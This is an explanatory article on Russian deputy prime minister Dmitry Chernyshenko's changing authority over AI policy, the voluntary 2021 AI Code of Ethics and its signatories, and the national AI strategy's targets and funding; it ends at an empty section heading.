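# Dmitry Chernyshenko and Russia's AI ethics code, national AI strategy and AI law

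## Chernyshenko's career and his changing authority over AI policy

Dmitry Chernyshenko (born 1968) is a Russian politician and former business executive who has been a deputy prime minister since January 2020. He has been responsible for state policy on artificial intelligence since 30 October 2026, when he took it on along with the rest of digital policy. He had also supervised digital policy from 2020 to May 2024. During that earlier period he promoted the AI Code of Ethics, a voluntary code for civilian AI that Russian companies first signed in October 2021, and spoke for the national AI strategy, the presidential document that sets the country's goals for the technology. Between those two periods, another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, held the digital portfolio. During Grigorenko's tenure, the government prepared its 2026 law on large foundation models (general-purpose AI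 models that developers can adapt to many tasks).

Chernyshenko became known for leading Sochi's bid for the 2014 Winter Olympics and then the organising committee for the Games. The bid first brought him to President Vladimir Putin's attention, according to the political analyst Stanovaya in *Russia’s New Government Is Its Least Political Yet* (2020). He went on to head Volga Group, the holding company of Putin's associate Gennady Timchenko, and later the Kontinental Hockey League and Gazprom-Media, a large media group. He was chairing Gazprom-Media's board when Mikhail Mishustin, the new prime minister, brought him into the cabinet, according to Meduza's *Russian prime minister Mikhail Mishustin announces new cabinet* (2020).

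Stanovaya also describes him as a friend of Mishustin. The two men had neighbouring dachas outside Moscow, and Mishustin sat on the board of the hockey club CSKA Moscow while Chernyshenko ran the league. The friendship has some bearing on Chernyshenko's later career, because Russia's prime minister decides what each deputy supervises.

### What a deputy prime minister can decide

Most Russian deputy prime ministers supervise several ministries, along with agencies and spending programmes, rather than running one ministry themselves. They chair the commissions where ministries settle their differences, press officials to meet targets and report to their own superiors. The Ministry of Digital Development, for instance, has its own minister, Maksut Shadayev, whichever deputy prime minister supervises it.

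Since a 2020 constitutional amendment, parliament has had to approve candidates for deputy prime minister before the president appoints them. The May 2024 cabinet was the first to go through this procedure, according to TASS's *PM Mishustin to chair first meeting of Russia’s new cabinet* (2024). The prime minister assigns the deputies' duties after they are appointed and can change them at any time. Mishustin has moved responsibility for AI between his deputies without any new law.

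The larger decisions are made above this level. Putin approved the national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019, three months before Chernyshenko joined the government, so the original strategy cannot be Chernyshenko's work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides the decree in English as *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019). In it, Putin also ordered the government to draw up a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", report to him every year on the strategy's progress, and fund it in the budgets for 2020 to 2030.

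A strategy sets goals, and a federal project is the government programme, with a budget and targets, that pursues them. A national project contains several federal projects. The federal AI project now belongs to the national project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" (the Data Economy project), which began in 2025. Interfax (2025) reported that Grigorenko described the AI project as a key element of it. For laws, a ministry typically drafts the bill, parliament passes it and the president signs it. A deputy prime minister can influence the drafts of all these documents but cannot approve a strategy or enact a law.

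The ministry leading on AI has also changed twice. In December 2019 the government was moving responsibility for AI from the communications ministry, now the Ministry of Digital Development, to the Ministry of Economic Development. Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy economy minister, explained in Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry creating artificial intelligence dept* that officials had at first treated AI as a digital technology, but its importance to the economy made it her ministry's responsibility. Mishustin later reversed the move. The Ministry of Digital Development again led on AI from 1 September 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024).

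Companies also have a role in AI policy, above all Sber (formally Sberbank), the state-controlled bank that is also one of the country's main AI developers. In a notice setting out its role as the main AI policymaking body, available in CSET's translation as *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Economic Development announced a subcommittee on AI co-chaired by the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Sber's chief executive, German Gref. Chernyshenko sat on Sber's supervisory board in 2020 and 2021. Sber and the internet company Yandex also belong to the AI Alliance, the association of large Russian companies that developed the AI Code of Ethics with state support. The Alliance has no government powers, but it did not need them for the code, which is voluntary.

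### The first digital portfolio, 2020 to 2024

In January 2020 Chernyshenko became responsible for the digital economy, innovation, media, culture, tourism and sport, according to IntelliNews' *Who's who in the new Russian government*. Two days after the appointment, Stanovaya introduced him as the deputy prime minister for culture, tourism and sport and did not mention his responsibility for the digital economy.

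He had real authority over AI in these years, but its extent is hard to determine. He supervised digital policy, while the Ministry of Economic Development led on AI. When the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, voted on his reappointment in 2024, the only part of that ministry's work listed under him was tourism, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Chernyshenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024). Under the division of duties published a week later, however, he was to "continue" overseeing support for AI research and the training of AI specialists, so he must have held those duties already. These lists do not show how far he could direct the economy ministry's AI department, so it is unsafe to attribute every AI decision before May 2024 to him.

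### Grigorenko's tenure, May 2024 to October 2026

The change came with the new cabinet formed after Putin's fifth inauguration. On 11 May 2024 the government announced that Grigorenko, already a deputy prime minister and head of the government staff, would take over digital development and communications. He had made his career in the tax service, which Mishustin ran before becoming prime minister. The Duma approved Grigorenko's candidacy on 13 May, and Mishustin published the division of duties on 20 May.

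IEU Monitoring (2024) published a translation of the government's explanation. Boris Belyakov, the prime minister's press secretary, said that the IT industry had grown fast under Chernyshenko despite sanctions, that the task now was to put the new platforms to use, and that Grigorenko had the experience to do this. A press secretary would probably have said much the same when announcing a demotion, so the praise is weak evidence of how Chernyshenko had performed. The statement is much stronger evidence of who would take on which responsibilities, since the government was describing its own decision.

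Chernyshenko lost the digital portfolio but kept some duties connected with AI. Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024) lists innovation, support for AI research and development, and the training of AI specialists among the duties he kept, along with higher education, science, tourism, sport and the mass media. It lists schools, vocational education and youth policy as new duties. He still supervised the Ministry of Digital Development, but only its work on mass communications and the media. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, named science, universities and education as Chernyshenko's strategic areas.

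Over the next two years Mishustin and Putin moved most of the remaining AI duties to Grigorenko. The ministry he now supervised took over AI in September 2024. In December Mishustin put him in charge of several of the government's "high-tech areas", fields in which it has agreements with large companies. His areas included AI, quantum computing, mobile networks and software, according to Interfax's *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024). First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov coordinated the high-tech areas as a whole. In June 2025 the government was setting up an AI Development Center, a project office meant to coordinate everyone working on AI in Russia, and Interfax named Grigorenko as its overseer.

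Grigorenko's office also explained the government's plans for a framework AI law in February 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). He was still presenting the new AI law to the public in late September, a month before he left.

AI decisions from these two and a half years should therefore be attributed to Grigorenko or the ministry concerned, unless a document or public statement connects Chernyshenko with them. Research support and training are a partial exception because Chernyshenko continued to supervise both, but his supervision alone does not show that he made a particular decision.

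### The return of the portfolio

In October 2026 Putin released Grigorenko from his post, and Grigorenko became a deputy chairman of Sber's management board. On 30 October Mishustin divided Grigorenko's duties among several colleagues. Kommersant's *Михаил Мишустин распределил обязанности между вице-премьерами* (2026) described the digital agenda as "returning" to Chernyshenko. The trade publication CNews likewise ran the headline *Российские ИТ и телеком вернулись к прежнему куратору в Правительстве* (2026), or "Russian IT and telecoms have returned to their former supervisor in the government".

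He did not simply get his old job back, however. The new brief names AI policy outright and comes on top of the duties he already had. The government press service's list, which the state agency Prime published as Prime's *Вице-премьер Чернышенко будет отвечать за цифровое развитие* (2026), covers:

- state policy on the introduction, development and use of AI;
- the digital transformation of public administration, and the conditions for it in the economy and social services;
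- three national projects: the Data Economy project, "Youth and Children" and "Tourism and Hospitality";
- state programmes and federal projects in information technology and communications, state information resources, and the tariffs of telecoms monopolies;
- long-term orders meant to create demand for civilian electronics;
- the Ministry of Digital Development;
- Roskomnadzor, the regulator of communications, information technology and the mass media, which also blocks websites;
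- the work of Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation that brings technology companies together with the state.

Irina Okladnikova, the new head of the government staff, took over some of Grigorenko's powers. She has general control of how all the national projects are carried out, the organisation of the government's work on bills, and the efficiency of budget spending, according to Moskva News Agency's *Мишустин утвердил распределение обязанностей между вице-премьерами*. She is also responsible for the state's inspection and enforcement work, the digital side of which is expressly outside Chernyshenko's brief. Grigorenko had headed the government staff while overseeing AI policy. Chernyshenko now oversees AI policy but does not head the staff, so he will need Okladnikova's cooperation to move a bill or defend a programme's results.

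In his first statements after returning, he stressed continuity. In Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*, he recalled that the government had introduced heads of digital transformation in 2020 and had supported the IT industry under sanctions. He named cybersecurity, AI, data backup and new services in the state-backed messenger Max as priorities, and said the national AI strategy would soon be updated. He also gave regions that had carried out less than 70% of their digital transformation programmes a week to submit detailed plans. His office added that 89 regions (Russia's own count, which includes annexed Ukrainian territory) had already set up AI commissions under their governors. He had held the portfolio again for a few weeks at most, so much of that groundwork was probably done under Grigorenko.

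### The presidential commission on AI

On 26 November 2026 Putin made Chernyshenko co-chair of the presidential commission on the development of AI technologies, replacing Grigorenko. Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026) describes the commission's task as coordinating the authorities, the central bank and other organisations in developing and introducing AI. Its members come from the state and from companies, including Sber and Yandex. The other original co-chair, Maxim Oreshkin, stays in place under the reported changes. He is a deputy head of the presidential administration, so Chernyshenko shares the chair with an official who works for Putin rather than Mishustin.

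Putin ordered the commission's creation after an AI conference in November 2025. In February 2026 the presidential aide Alexei Dyumin presented it as a matter of state, technological and "value sovereignty", in remarks published by the Institute of the Information Society (2026). Putin set it up on 26 February. It first met on 15 May, and the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026) records that members discussed foreign cooperation, the export of Russian AI, and a national plan for introducing AI across the economy, social services and government from 2027 to 2030. The participants also declared products of Sber and Yandex, both of which are represented on the commission, to be among the best in the world.

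The second meeting, planned for June, took place on 15 July. The ministers of finance, industry and digital development attended, as did Gref and an adviser to Yandex's chief executive, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Grigorenko co-chaired both meetings, so Chernyshenko was not chairing when work on the 2027–2030 plan began.

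The government also has a subcommission on AI within its commission on digital development, a separate body with a similar name. Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026) reports that Chernyshenko now heads this subcommission as well, and that he is deputy chair of the parent commission and chair of its presidium. The Ministry of Digital Development helps to fund Life.ru. The subcommission deals with more practical questions. Vedomosti's *АНО «Цифровая экономика» запустит рабочую группу по господдержке ИИ* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Digital Economy organisation was forming a working group on state support for AI within the subcommission. Chernyshenko now coordinates that organisation too, so he oversees both the channel through which companies submit proposals on state support and the subcommission that receives them.

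## The 2021 AI Code of Ethics and its promotion abroad

Chernyshenko spoke in support of the AI Code of Ethics at its signing in 2021 and at several later ceremonies, though he did not write it. He was still quoting it in September 2026, when Grigorenko held the digital portfolio.

### Drafting and signing

In December 2020 Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for AI and said that the industry should help to shape it, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The AI Alliance wrote the code during 2021 with the Analytical Center, a research body attached to the government, and the Ministry of Economic Development, which then led the government's work on AI. HSE University, a large state university in Moscow, reported that its experts and other academics took part. The AI Alliance's announcement of the signing said that the drafters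 also discussed the text at the Digital Economy organisation, the upper house of parliament and the Civic Chamber, a consultative body. Kommersant (2021) noted that until then only three Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had rules of this kind.

Neither TASS nor HSE University lists Chernyshenko among the code's drafters. He was also not the only senior official behind the code. The Presidential Administration supported the drafting, and its first deputy chief of staff, Sergey Kiriyenko, attended the signing with Chernyshenko.

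The signing took place in Moscow on 26 October 2021, at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". All six members of the Alliance signed: Sber, Yandex, the telecoms company MTS, the social media company VK, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state-run Russian Direct Investment Fund. Other signatories included the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom and several universities.

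Chernyshenko told the forum that the code fully met Putin's request. According to HSE University, he called AI a "civilizational project" and named transparency, the protection of human rights and precise wording as the code's key principles. According to ITMO University, one of the signatories, he also cited a poll that put Russians' trust in AI at 48%, which he called quite high. He added that people needed concrete reasons to feel protected, and that the state should provide them through regulation as well as ethics.

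He said more than 500 experts had taken part and produced over 300 proposals, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics by end of 2021*. The Alliance later put the number of experts at more than 1,000 in an explainer for would-be signatories. These figures don't measure how much the drafters changed the text in response.

Chernyshenko later sometimes described the code as stronger than it was. In June 2022 he said that companies using AI must comply with "strict standards of ethics", according to AI Alliance's *Twenty organizations have joined the AI Ethics Code* (2022). That November he called the code "the key guideline" for developing safe AI in Russia. A year later, in AI Alliance's *AI Journey* (2023), he called it the country's "first soft regulation tool", which is more accurate, since soft regulation means rules that organisations follow by choice.

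### What the code contains

The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* covers every stage of an AI system's life, from design to everyday use. It applies only to civilian systems, and only to ethical questions that laws, international rules and technical regulations do not already settle. It addresses organisations and people it calls "AI actors", including developers, data suppliers, operators, customers and officials who write AI rules.

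Six principles head its main section:

- Protecting people's interests and rights is the main priority in developing AI.
- Those who create and use AI must recognise their responsibility.
- Humans are always responsible for the consequences of using AI.
- Organisations should use AI for its intended purpose and where it will benefit people.
- The interests of developing AI outweigh the interests of competition.
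- Information about AI's capabilities and risks should be as transparent and reliable as possible.

Each principle has more detailed provisions, whose force depends on the verb used. Signatories "must" comply with national law, "should" ensure human supervision and "are encouraged to" assess risks. The strongest wording often repeats a duty that the law already imposes. Although Chernyshenko praised precise wording, many of the other provisions let signatories decide how much to do.

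The code says signatories should check that their data and algorithms do not involve "intentional discrimination". Yet AI systems often discriminate without anyone intending it, because they learn from records of past decisions. The Alliance's own explainer opens its list of ethical problems with such a case, a recruiting tool that favoured men because of patterns in old hiring data. For unintended bias, the code only encourages signatories to create and use tools that detect and prevent discrimination. It also allows an organisation to treat groups of users differently by factors such as age, gender or social status, and does not count this as discrimination if the organisation openly declares it.

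Under the code's risk-based approach, the effort a signatory puts into ethics should be proportional to the danger its system poses. Signatories should consider both known and possible risks, how likely each one is and how much harm it could do. The text sets no risk categories or thresholds and leaves the method of assessment for later. In special cases involving critical uses, it encourages assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, as long as this does not harm the system's performance or security and protects the developer's trade secrets. Ruslan Ibragimov, HSE University's director of legal research, overstated this commitment when he said at the time that the code "prescribes the need for an independent assessment".

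The code is firmer on human responsibility. Signatories should not hand moral choices to an AI system, and a person must always be responsible for what the system does. They should also keep records where appropriate and let people cancel a system's important decisions where this is reasonably possible. In a lecture at a youth festival on 14 September 2026, Chernyshenko said that a human must remain responsible for decisions based on AI's recommendations. The state broadcaster RT (2026) presented his remarks as an extract from the code. But the code defines a responsible "person" as either an individual or a legal entity, so a company can be responsible without naming any employee.

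The provisions on the priority of development over competition are milder than their heading suggests. They encourage developers to compare their systems honestly, warn one another about critical vulnerabilities, share data and make their products compatible. None of them ranks development above safety, and the first lists fair competition as one of its aims.

The code also has a provision headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems", meaning systems that repeatedly make themselves more capable, although its text covers a slightly different subject, "universal ('general') AI". The provision encourages developers to cooperate in identifying such systems and preventing threats from them, and provides that the state should control their use. This is a notable concession for a voluntary industry code, although the text does not describe what state control would involve.

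### Joining and oversight

An organisation joins by applying to the commission for the AI Code of Ethics, which keeps a public register of signatories. It should appoint an AI ethics officer, preferably when it joins and otherwise within two months. The officer is responsible for implementing the code inside the organisation and acts as its contact on ethical questions. Larger or more cautious signatories can also set up internal ethics commissions.

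The central commission consists mostly of signatories. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, and other members come from Yandex, MTS, universities and the Analytical Center, according to the code's official website. Working groups cover subjects such as medicine, education and justice. One group is responsible for drawing up compliance criteria and assessing signatories against them. Neznamov belongs to that group, so the industry is largely assessing itself.

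The commission has produced guidance on self-driving cars, recommendation systems and digital replicas of people. There is also a separate code for healthcare and a 2024 white paper that more than 90 experts worked on, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025). Many voluntary codes lead to less. Signatories can still choose whether to follow the guidance, and the code contains no fine, suspension or expulsion for those who do not.

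The code does give companies a practical reason to sign. Joining and following it "may be taken into account" when an organisation seeks support measures or deals with other AI actors. But whoever awards the support can check the register of signatories far more easily than a company's conduct.

### A worked example: a bank that signs

VTB, Gazprombank and several other banks appear on the AI Alliance's October 2025 list of Russian signatories. A bank like these could sign the code and then introduce a model that recommends which loan applications to approve.

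Within two months the bank should have an ethics officer. Before using the model, it should weigh the risks to applicants and check its data for intentional discrimination. The code also encourages it to look for unintended bias, for example against applicants from poorer districts. The bank can group customers by age without breaching the provision on discrimination if it openly declares that it does so. Once the model is running, the bank should supervise it, keep suitable records and, where reasonable, allow a person to reverse a decision. The code encourages the bank to tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, since a loan can greatly affect someone's life, and to let them end the interaction.

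Suppose the bank does none of this. A rejected applicant can submit a request through the code's website, and the commission undertakes to review it and reply. The working group on compliance could examine the bank. But the code gives neither body the power to make the bank change its model or compensate the applicant. The bank might be embarrassed, or lose any advantage that signing gave it in seeking state support. Laws on personal data and lending would apply to the bank whether or not it had signed.

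A hospital using a model to choose patients for extra care would be in much the same position. It could consult the healthcare code for more specific advice, but the main code sets no penalty for ignoring that advice.

### How many organisations have signed

At the 2021 forum, Chernyshenko forecast that more than 100 organisations would sign by the end of the year. About 30 had joined after the AI Journey conference that November, according to the code's website, and the total was only "more than 60" in June 2022. It had passed 100 by September, according to AI Alliance's *New organizations joined the AI Ethics Code at the Eastern Economic Forum* (2022). Chernyshenko gave a total of 113 in November 2022, in AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*.

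In June 2022 he had also said that 20 federal agencies were ready to join. The October 2025 list includes many state universities, institutes and hospitals but no federal ministry.

The number of signatories grew faster later on, passing 330 in November 2023 and reaching 820 on 18 September 2024. AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) and DataGuidance both reported that 423 organisations joined at a single technology congress that September. More than half of all signatories therefore joined on one day.

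Most of them probably joined through two trade associations, the software industry's Russoft and a group of AI laboratories. The congress was the first time organisations could join through an association, as "associate signatories". The Alliance defines this status as "declarative adherence" with no part in the commission or in the network of ethics officers, so an associate signatory commits to even less than the bank in the example.

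The Alliance claimed more than 900 signatories in June 2025, and its website showed 1,294 by April 2026. Its published lists have far fewer, with about 450 entries on the Russian list of October 2025 and 84 on the foreign list of June 2025. Together they fall about 370 short of the June 2025 total, which is not much less than the 423 signatories added in September 2024. The Russian list has a single entry for each of the two associations, so the total probably counts their members as well. The list also includes a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd, which are entitled to sign as users of AI. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many AI developers have accepted the code.

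### Who the foreign signatories are

The Global Digital Forum, a Russian-hosted conference, claimed in 2025 that the signatories included "more than 50 international companies". AI Alliance's *Foreign jurisdictions* (2025), the list published that April, has 51 entries, but many are universities, research institutes or associations rather than companies.

Eleven of the 51 are Belarusian. Most of these are state universities or scientific institutes, and one is Sber Bank, the Belarusian subsidiary of Sber. The other 40 include small technology firms from Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda, a science park in Havana, mobile and internet businesses from Central Asia, an association of electric vehicle drivers and a ministry of communication, apparently Syria's.

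In June 2025 another 33 organisations from 22 countries joined, and the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) put the foreign total at "over 80". The updated list from the AI Alliance (2025) has 84 numbered entries but names 80 organisations, because four appear twice. The newcomers include the University of Lisbon's law school, the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and a Saudi consultancy. The list includes none of the world's leading AI developers and no organisations from China or the United States.

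The new signatures are better evidence of Russia's ties with particular countries than of "the global demand for ethical standards in AI", which Neznamov said they confirmed. One signatory is the Ghana-Russia Center for Commerce and Relations, and the Alliance has signed up others at Russian events such as the Russia–Africa forum. Because the signatories are organisations, a country's appearance on the list does not mean that its government has endorsed the code.

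### Criticisms and the case for self-regulation

On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS (2021) that companies and government needed working processes as well as a declaration, and that written norms would hardly improve anyone's life unless people applied them. Her own industry had already adopted a code on the use of data in December 2019, and 40 companies had supported it in the almost two years since.

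The measures taken since then only partly meet her demand. Appointing ethics officers and setting up working groups are practical steps, but much of the news on the code's website is about new signatories, and signing the code does not show whether anyone has changed a product or abandoned a harmful one.

The code's exclusion of military AI is another weakness, because some of the gravest uses of AI are military. Rosatom, for example, signed the code and runs Russia's nuclear weapons industry as well as its civilian power stations, but the code doesn't apply to its military work. The code does at least state this limit at the start.

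Some signatories also sell contested civilian products. NTechLab and VisionLabs, both on the Russian list, develop facial recognition, which police can use to pick individuals out of a crowd. A VisionLabs representative sits on the commission's working group on AI in justice. Neither company has necessarily broken the code, but both were able to sign it without giving up a contested line of business. The code does not apply where the law already regulates how police use the technology. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation, suggested that large companies already relying on AI for many functions might find the code hard to put into practice.

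CNA nevertheless thought that the code might become a norm in Russian business, given the government's commitment and the industry's part in the drafting. Serebryanikova called self-regulation an important stage before state regulation, because ethical norms require judgement and some social agreement before they can become rigid rules. In TASS's *AI Code of Ethics will help eliminate risks*, Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the cybersecurity company InfoWatch, said that the code would remove some of AI's risks. Ibragimov expected its provisions to be included in technical standards and law, and in 2024 the senator Irina Rukavishnikova said that they might become the basis for federal laws.

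This is a reasonable defence of a first step taken in 2021, when lawmakers had little experience of the technology. It weakens each year that the code remains voluntary and its supporters measure success by the number of signatures. A preparatory stage should produce evidence about which rules work, so the commission would need to report how signatories behave.

### Chernyshenko on international cooperation

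From the start, officials presented the code as a way to help Russia abroad. At the 2021 forum Chernyshenko called Russia one of the world leaders in applying AI and said it was becoming a country where "ethics is put at the forefront of AI development". He added that the code's principles complied with the recommendations of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's 193 member states, including Russia, adopted their Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence only the following month, so he must have been comparing the code with a draft. The two documents share broad aims such as human rights and transparency, as most AI ethics codes do.

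Tatyana Matveeva, the head of the presidential department for information technology, gave the commercial reason at the same event, saying the code would help Russian developers enter foreign markets with confidence and win acceptance there. Chernyshenko later linked the code to a different goal. Organisations from Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Cuba were among those signing at the November 2023 ceremony, where he said the participants would help Russia achieve "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The goals are compatible, but foreign organisations have little obvious reason to care about Russia's technological sovereignty.

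The AI Alliance has done most of the work of offering the code to other countries. Its representatives presented the code to an advisory council on AI in Uzbekistan in October 2022, and the code's website lists a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran. An international expert council, with 40 members from 23 countries, is preparing a document on how different cultures interpret shared ethical principles. In 2024, Russoft's president, Valentin Makarov, argued for working through BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China, and called for its members to align their AI standards and regulation. The code has no Chinese signatories, which suggests that it has not yet done much to advance this alignment.

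On 28 November 2026, two days after Putin made him co-chair of the presidential commission on AI, Chernyshenko said at AI Journey in Moscow that Russia "has experience of international work in the field of artificial intelligence technology", according to Sputnik's *Russia Has International Work Experience in AI* (2026). RT carried the same sentence, quoting the state news agency RIA Novosti. Sputnik reported it alongside Putin's remark that leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen had discussed broad cooperation on AI. Neither outlet reported Chernyshenko naming a partner country or proposing any international rules. As reported, his remark offers Russia as a partner, as he had used the code to do in 2021, but does not specify what he would want other governments to agree to.

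## The national AI strategy and the programmes that carry it out

The national AI strategy mainly obliges the government, which has to fund research, computing and training, whereas the AI Code of Ethics recommends good conduct to companies and costs the state very little. Chernyshenko was supervising digital policy when Putin approved the revised strategy in February 2024.

### The 2019 strategy

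The original strategy, which Putin approved by Decree No. 490, covered the period up to 2030. Its goals were a better quality of life, national security and a competitive economy, including leading positions in AI worldwide. It set six objectives for reaching them: support for research, new software, better access to data, more computing hardware, more trained people, and a system of regulation.

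The strategy also has seven principles that those who carry it out must follow. Two of them, human rights and transparency, reappear in the code that companies signed two years later. Another is technological sovereignty, which the government was to pursue mainly by favouring domestic AI.

In CSET's translation, the strategy expresses confidence in Russia's chances, citing the country's record in mathematics and programming contests and its place among the top ten for publications in physics, mathematics and chemistry. It also acknowledges that neural networks are hard to interpret, so people may doubt and reject the results.

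CSET describes the strategy's goals, some due by 2024 and others by 2030, as qualitative, and goals of this kind are hard to fail. For example, an official can claim progress towards "leading positions" in almost any year, because nobody has defined what the country must achieve to hold them.

### The February 2024 revision

ChatGPT appeared three years after the first strategy and made parts of it look dated. At the AI Journey conference in November 2023, Putin announced a new edition with substantial amendments, which he said were needed because the technology was growing rapidly. According to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, the first change he named was broader research into generative AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

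Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The decree amended the 2019 strategy rather than replacing it and kept 2030 as the end date. TASS counted around 40 pages of changes to a document that had been about half that length.

Some of the changes updated the strategy's account of the world. The 2019 strategy said that a few leading companies were putting up barriers to competitors. The new text adds the sanctions of 2022 and 2023, which it describes as "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries".

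Other changes concerned terminology. DataGuidance lists "dataset", "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new definitions. The main new concept was large generative models. The 2019 text had already defined a dataset and described strong AI as a system able to solve varied problems and adapt to changing conditions, as a person can.

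The decree also moved AI into the government's next round of programmes. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) lists a deadline of 1 July 2024 for this step, which led to the federal AI project being included in the Data Economy project.

### Targets for 2030

The most useful change was the addition of numbers. Decree 124 set targets for 2030 and compared most of them with figures for 2022. These are the main ones apart from the GDP target:

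| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined power of Russian supercomputers | 0.073 exaflops | at least 1 exaflop |
| University graduates in AI each year | about 3,000 | at least 15,500 |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | at least 80% |
| Priority sectors highly ready to adopt AI | 12% | at least 95% |
| Organisations' spending on adopting and using AI | 123 billion roubles | at least 850 billion roubles |
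| Public trust in AI | 55% | at least 80% |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Reaching the target would mean increasing Russia's supercomputing power almost fourteenfold while export controls make advanced chips hard to buy. The target is still modest by international standards. The American supercomputer Frontier alone passed one exaflop in 2022. The size of the target also depends on how officials measure computing power, because chips perform far more calculations per second at the lower precision common in AI work than at the high precision used to rank supercomputers.

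The targets for adoption are less reliable measures of progress. A sector can be "ready" for AI without using it much, and a worker who has taken a short course might count as having AI skills. Spending is easier to measure, but a company can spend heavily on a system that does not work. Results for the trust target depend on how pollsters word the question. In 2021 Chernyshenko cited a poll that put trust at 48%.

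### The 11.2 trillion rouble target

The figure Chernyshenko quotes most often is AI's contribution to Russia's gross domestic product (GDP). According to Prime, he said in November 2026 that the target was "at least" 11.2 trillion roubles of cumulative GDP growth by 2030.

The 11.2 trillion roubles is a cumulative figure, which adds together the gains from each year. If AI added 1 trillion roubles to GDP in the first year, 2 trillion in the second and 3 trillion in the third, the cumulative total would be 6 trillion, although the economy in the third year would be only 3 trillion larger than it would have been without AI. Russia's GDP was about 200 trillion roubles in 2024. If the 11.2 trillion accumulates over six years, it averages less than 2 trillion a year, or under 1% of GDP, which would be a worthwhile gain but far from a transformation of the economy.

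The figure has also changed its meaning over time. In September 2023, before the revision, Chernyshenko's office gave it as a forecast for the total by 2030 "with maximum investments over 5 years", according to TASS's *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*. In May 2024 the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), an account of a government session that Chernyshenko chaired, put the expected effect at "up to" 11.2 trillion. By November 2026 Chernyshenko was calling the figure a minimum. Because the 2023 forecast assumed maximum investment, the figure is a poor minimum unless that investment has been made.

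Chernyshenko's office disclosed the assumption about investment, but neither that statement nor his 2026 speech, as reported, says how the total was calculated. To check it, an outsider would need to know the starting year and how the forecasters estimated what GDP would have been without AI. GDP without AI is harder to establish, because when a bank that uses AI earns more, some of the increase may come from higher interest rates or other software.

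*Экономический эффект от внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2025), published by HSE University's statistical institute, estimates that AI will add 11.6 trillion roubles of value across all sectors of the economy in 2030 and 46.5 trillion in 2035. These appear to be amounts for single years. If so, HSE is far more optimistic than the government, and its 2030 figure is close to the official target of 11.2 trillion only by coincidence and doesn't confirm it.

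### From the strategy to spending

The government missed the December 2019 deadline that Decree 490 had set for the federal AI project. On 27 August 2020, the presidium of the government's commission on digital development approved the project's "passport", which sets out its targets and budget. The main spending began in 2021. The project was at first part of the national programme "Digital Economy". Its initial planned funding for 2021 to 2024 was roughly 30 billion roubles, mostly from the federal budget.

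That is a small sum for a country seeking a leading position in AI. According to the Eurasian Development Bank's *Искусственный интеллект в повестках стран — участниц ЕАБР* (2026), Sber invested $350 million in generative AI in 2024, a little over 30 billion roubles at that year's exchange rate. Sber, which is state-controlled, therefore spent about as much in one year as the government had first planned to spend in four.

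The project paid for university courses, gave grants to small AI companies and supported pilot schemes. Its best-known component is a group of AI research centres. In 2021 the government chose the first six, at HSE University, ITMO University, Innopolis University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Skoltech and the Institute for System Programming. It later added more. The centres receive state grants and are expected to work with companies that can use their results.

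Chernyshenko kept responsibility for AI research when he lost the digital portfolio in May 2024, and the centres became his main subject. On 30 May, ten days after the duties were redivided, he chaired the session on fundamental AI research. HSE reported that he also led a session at AI Journey where the centres presented their work. In another statement published by HSE, he said that the arrival of large language models had shifted the government's attention towards basic science, and that the centres were training scientists to adapt generative AI to the needs of industry. Adapting existing models is useful applied work, but a country that wants to lead in creating AI needs to do more than that.

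The "Digital Economy" programme ended in 2024, and the federal AI project became part of its successor, the Data Economy project. In February 2024 Putin promised the new project at least 700 billion roubles over six years, only part of which is for AI. *Нацпроект Экономика данных* (Shuklin, 2024), a presentation for Russia's Big Data Association, listed AI as one of many strands of the planned project. The others included digital platforms for government, domestic software, data networks, computing and cloud infrastructure, quantum technology, cybersecurity and training. Some of these, above all computing, would also help AI developers.

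### Claims of success and the evidence for them

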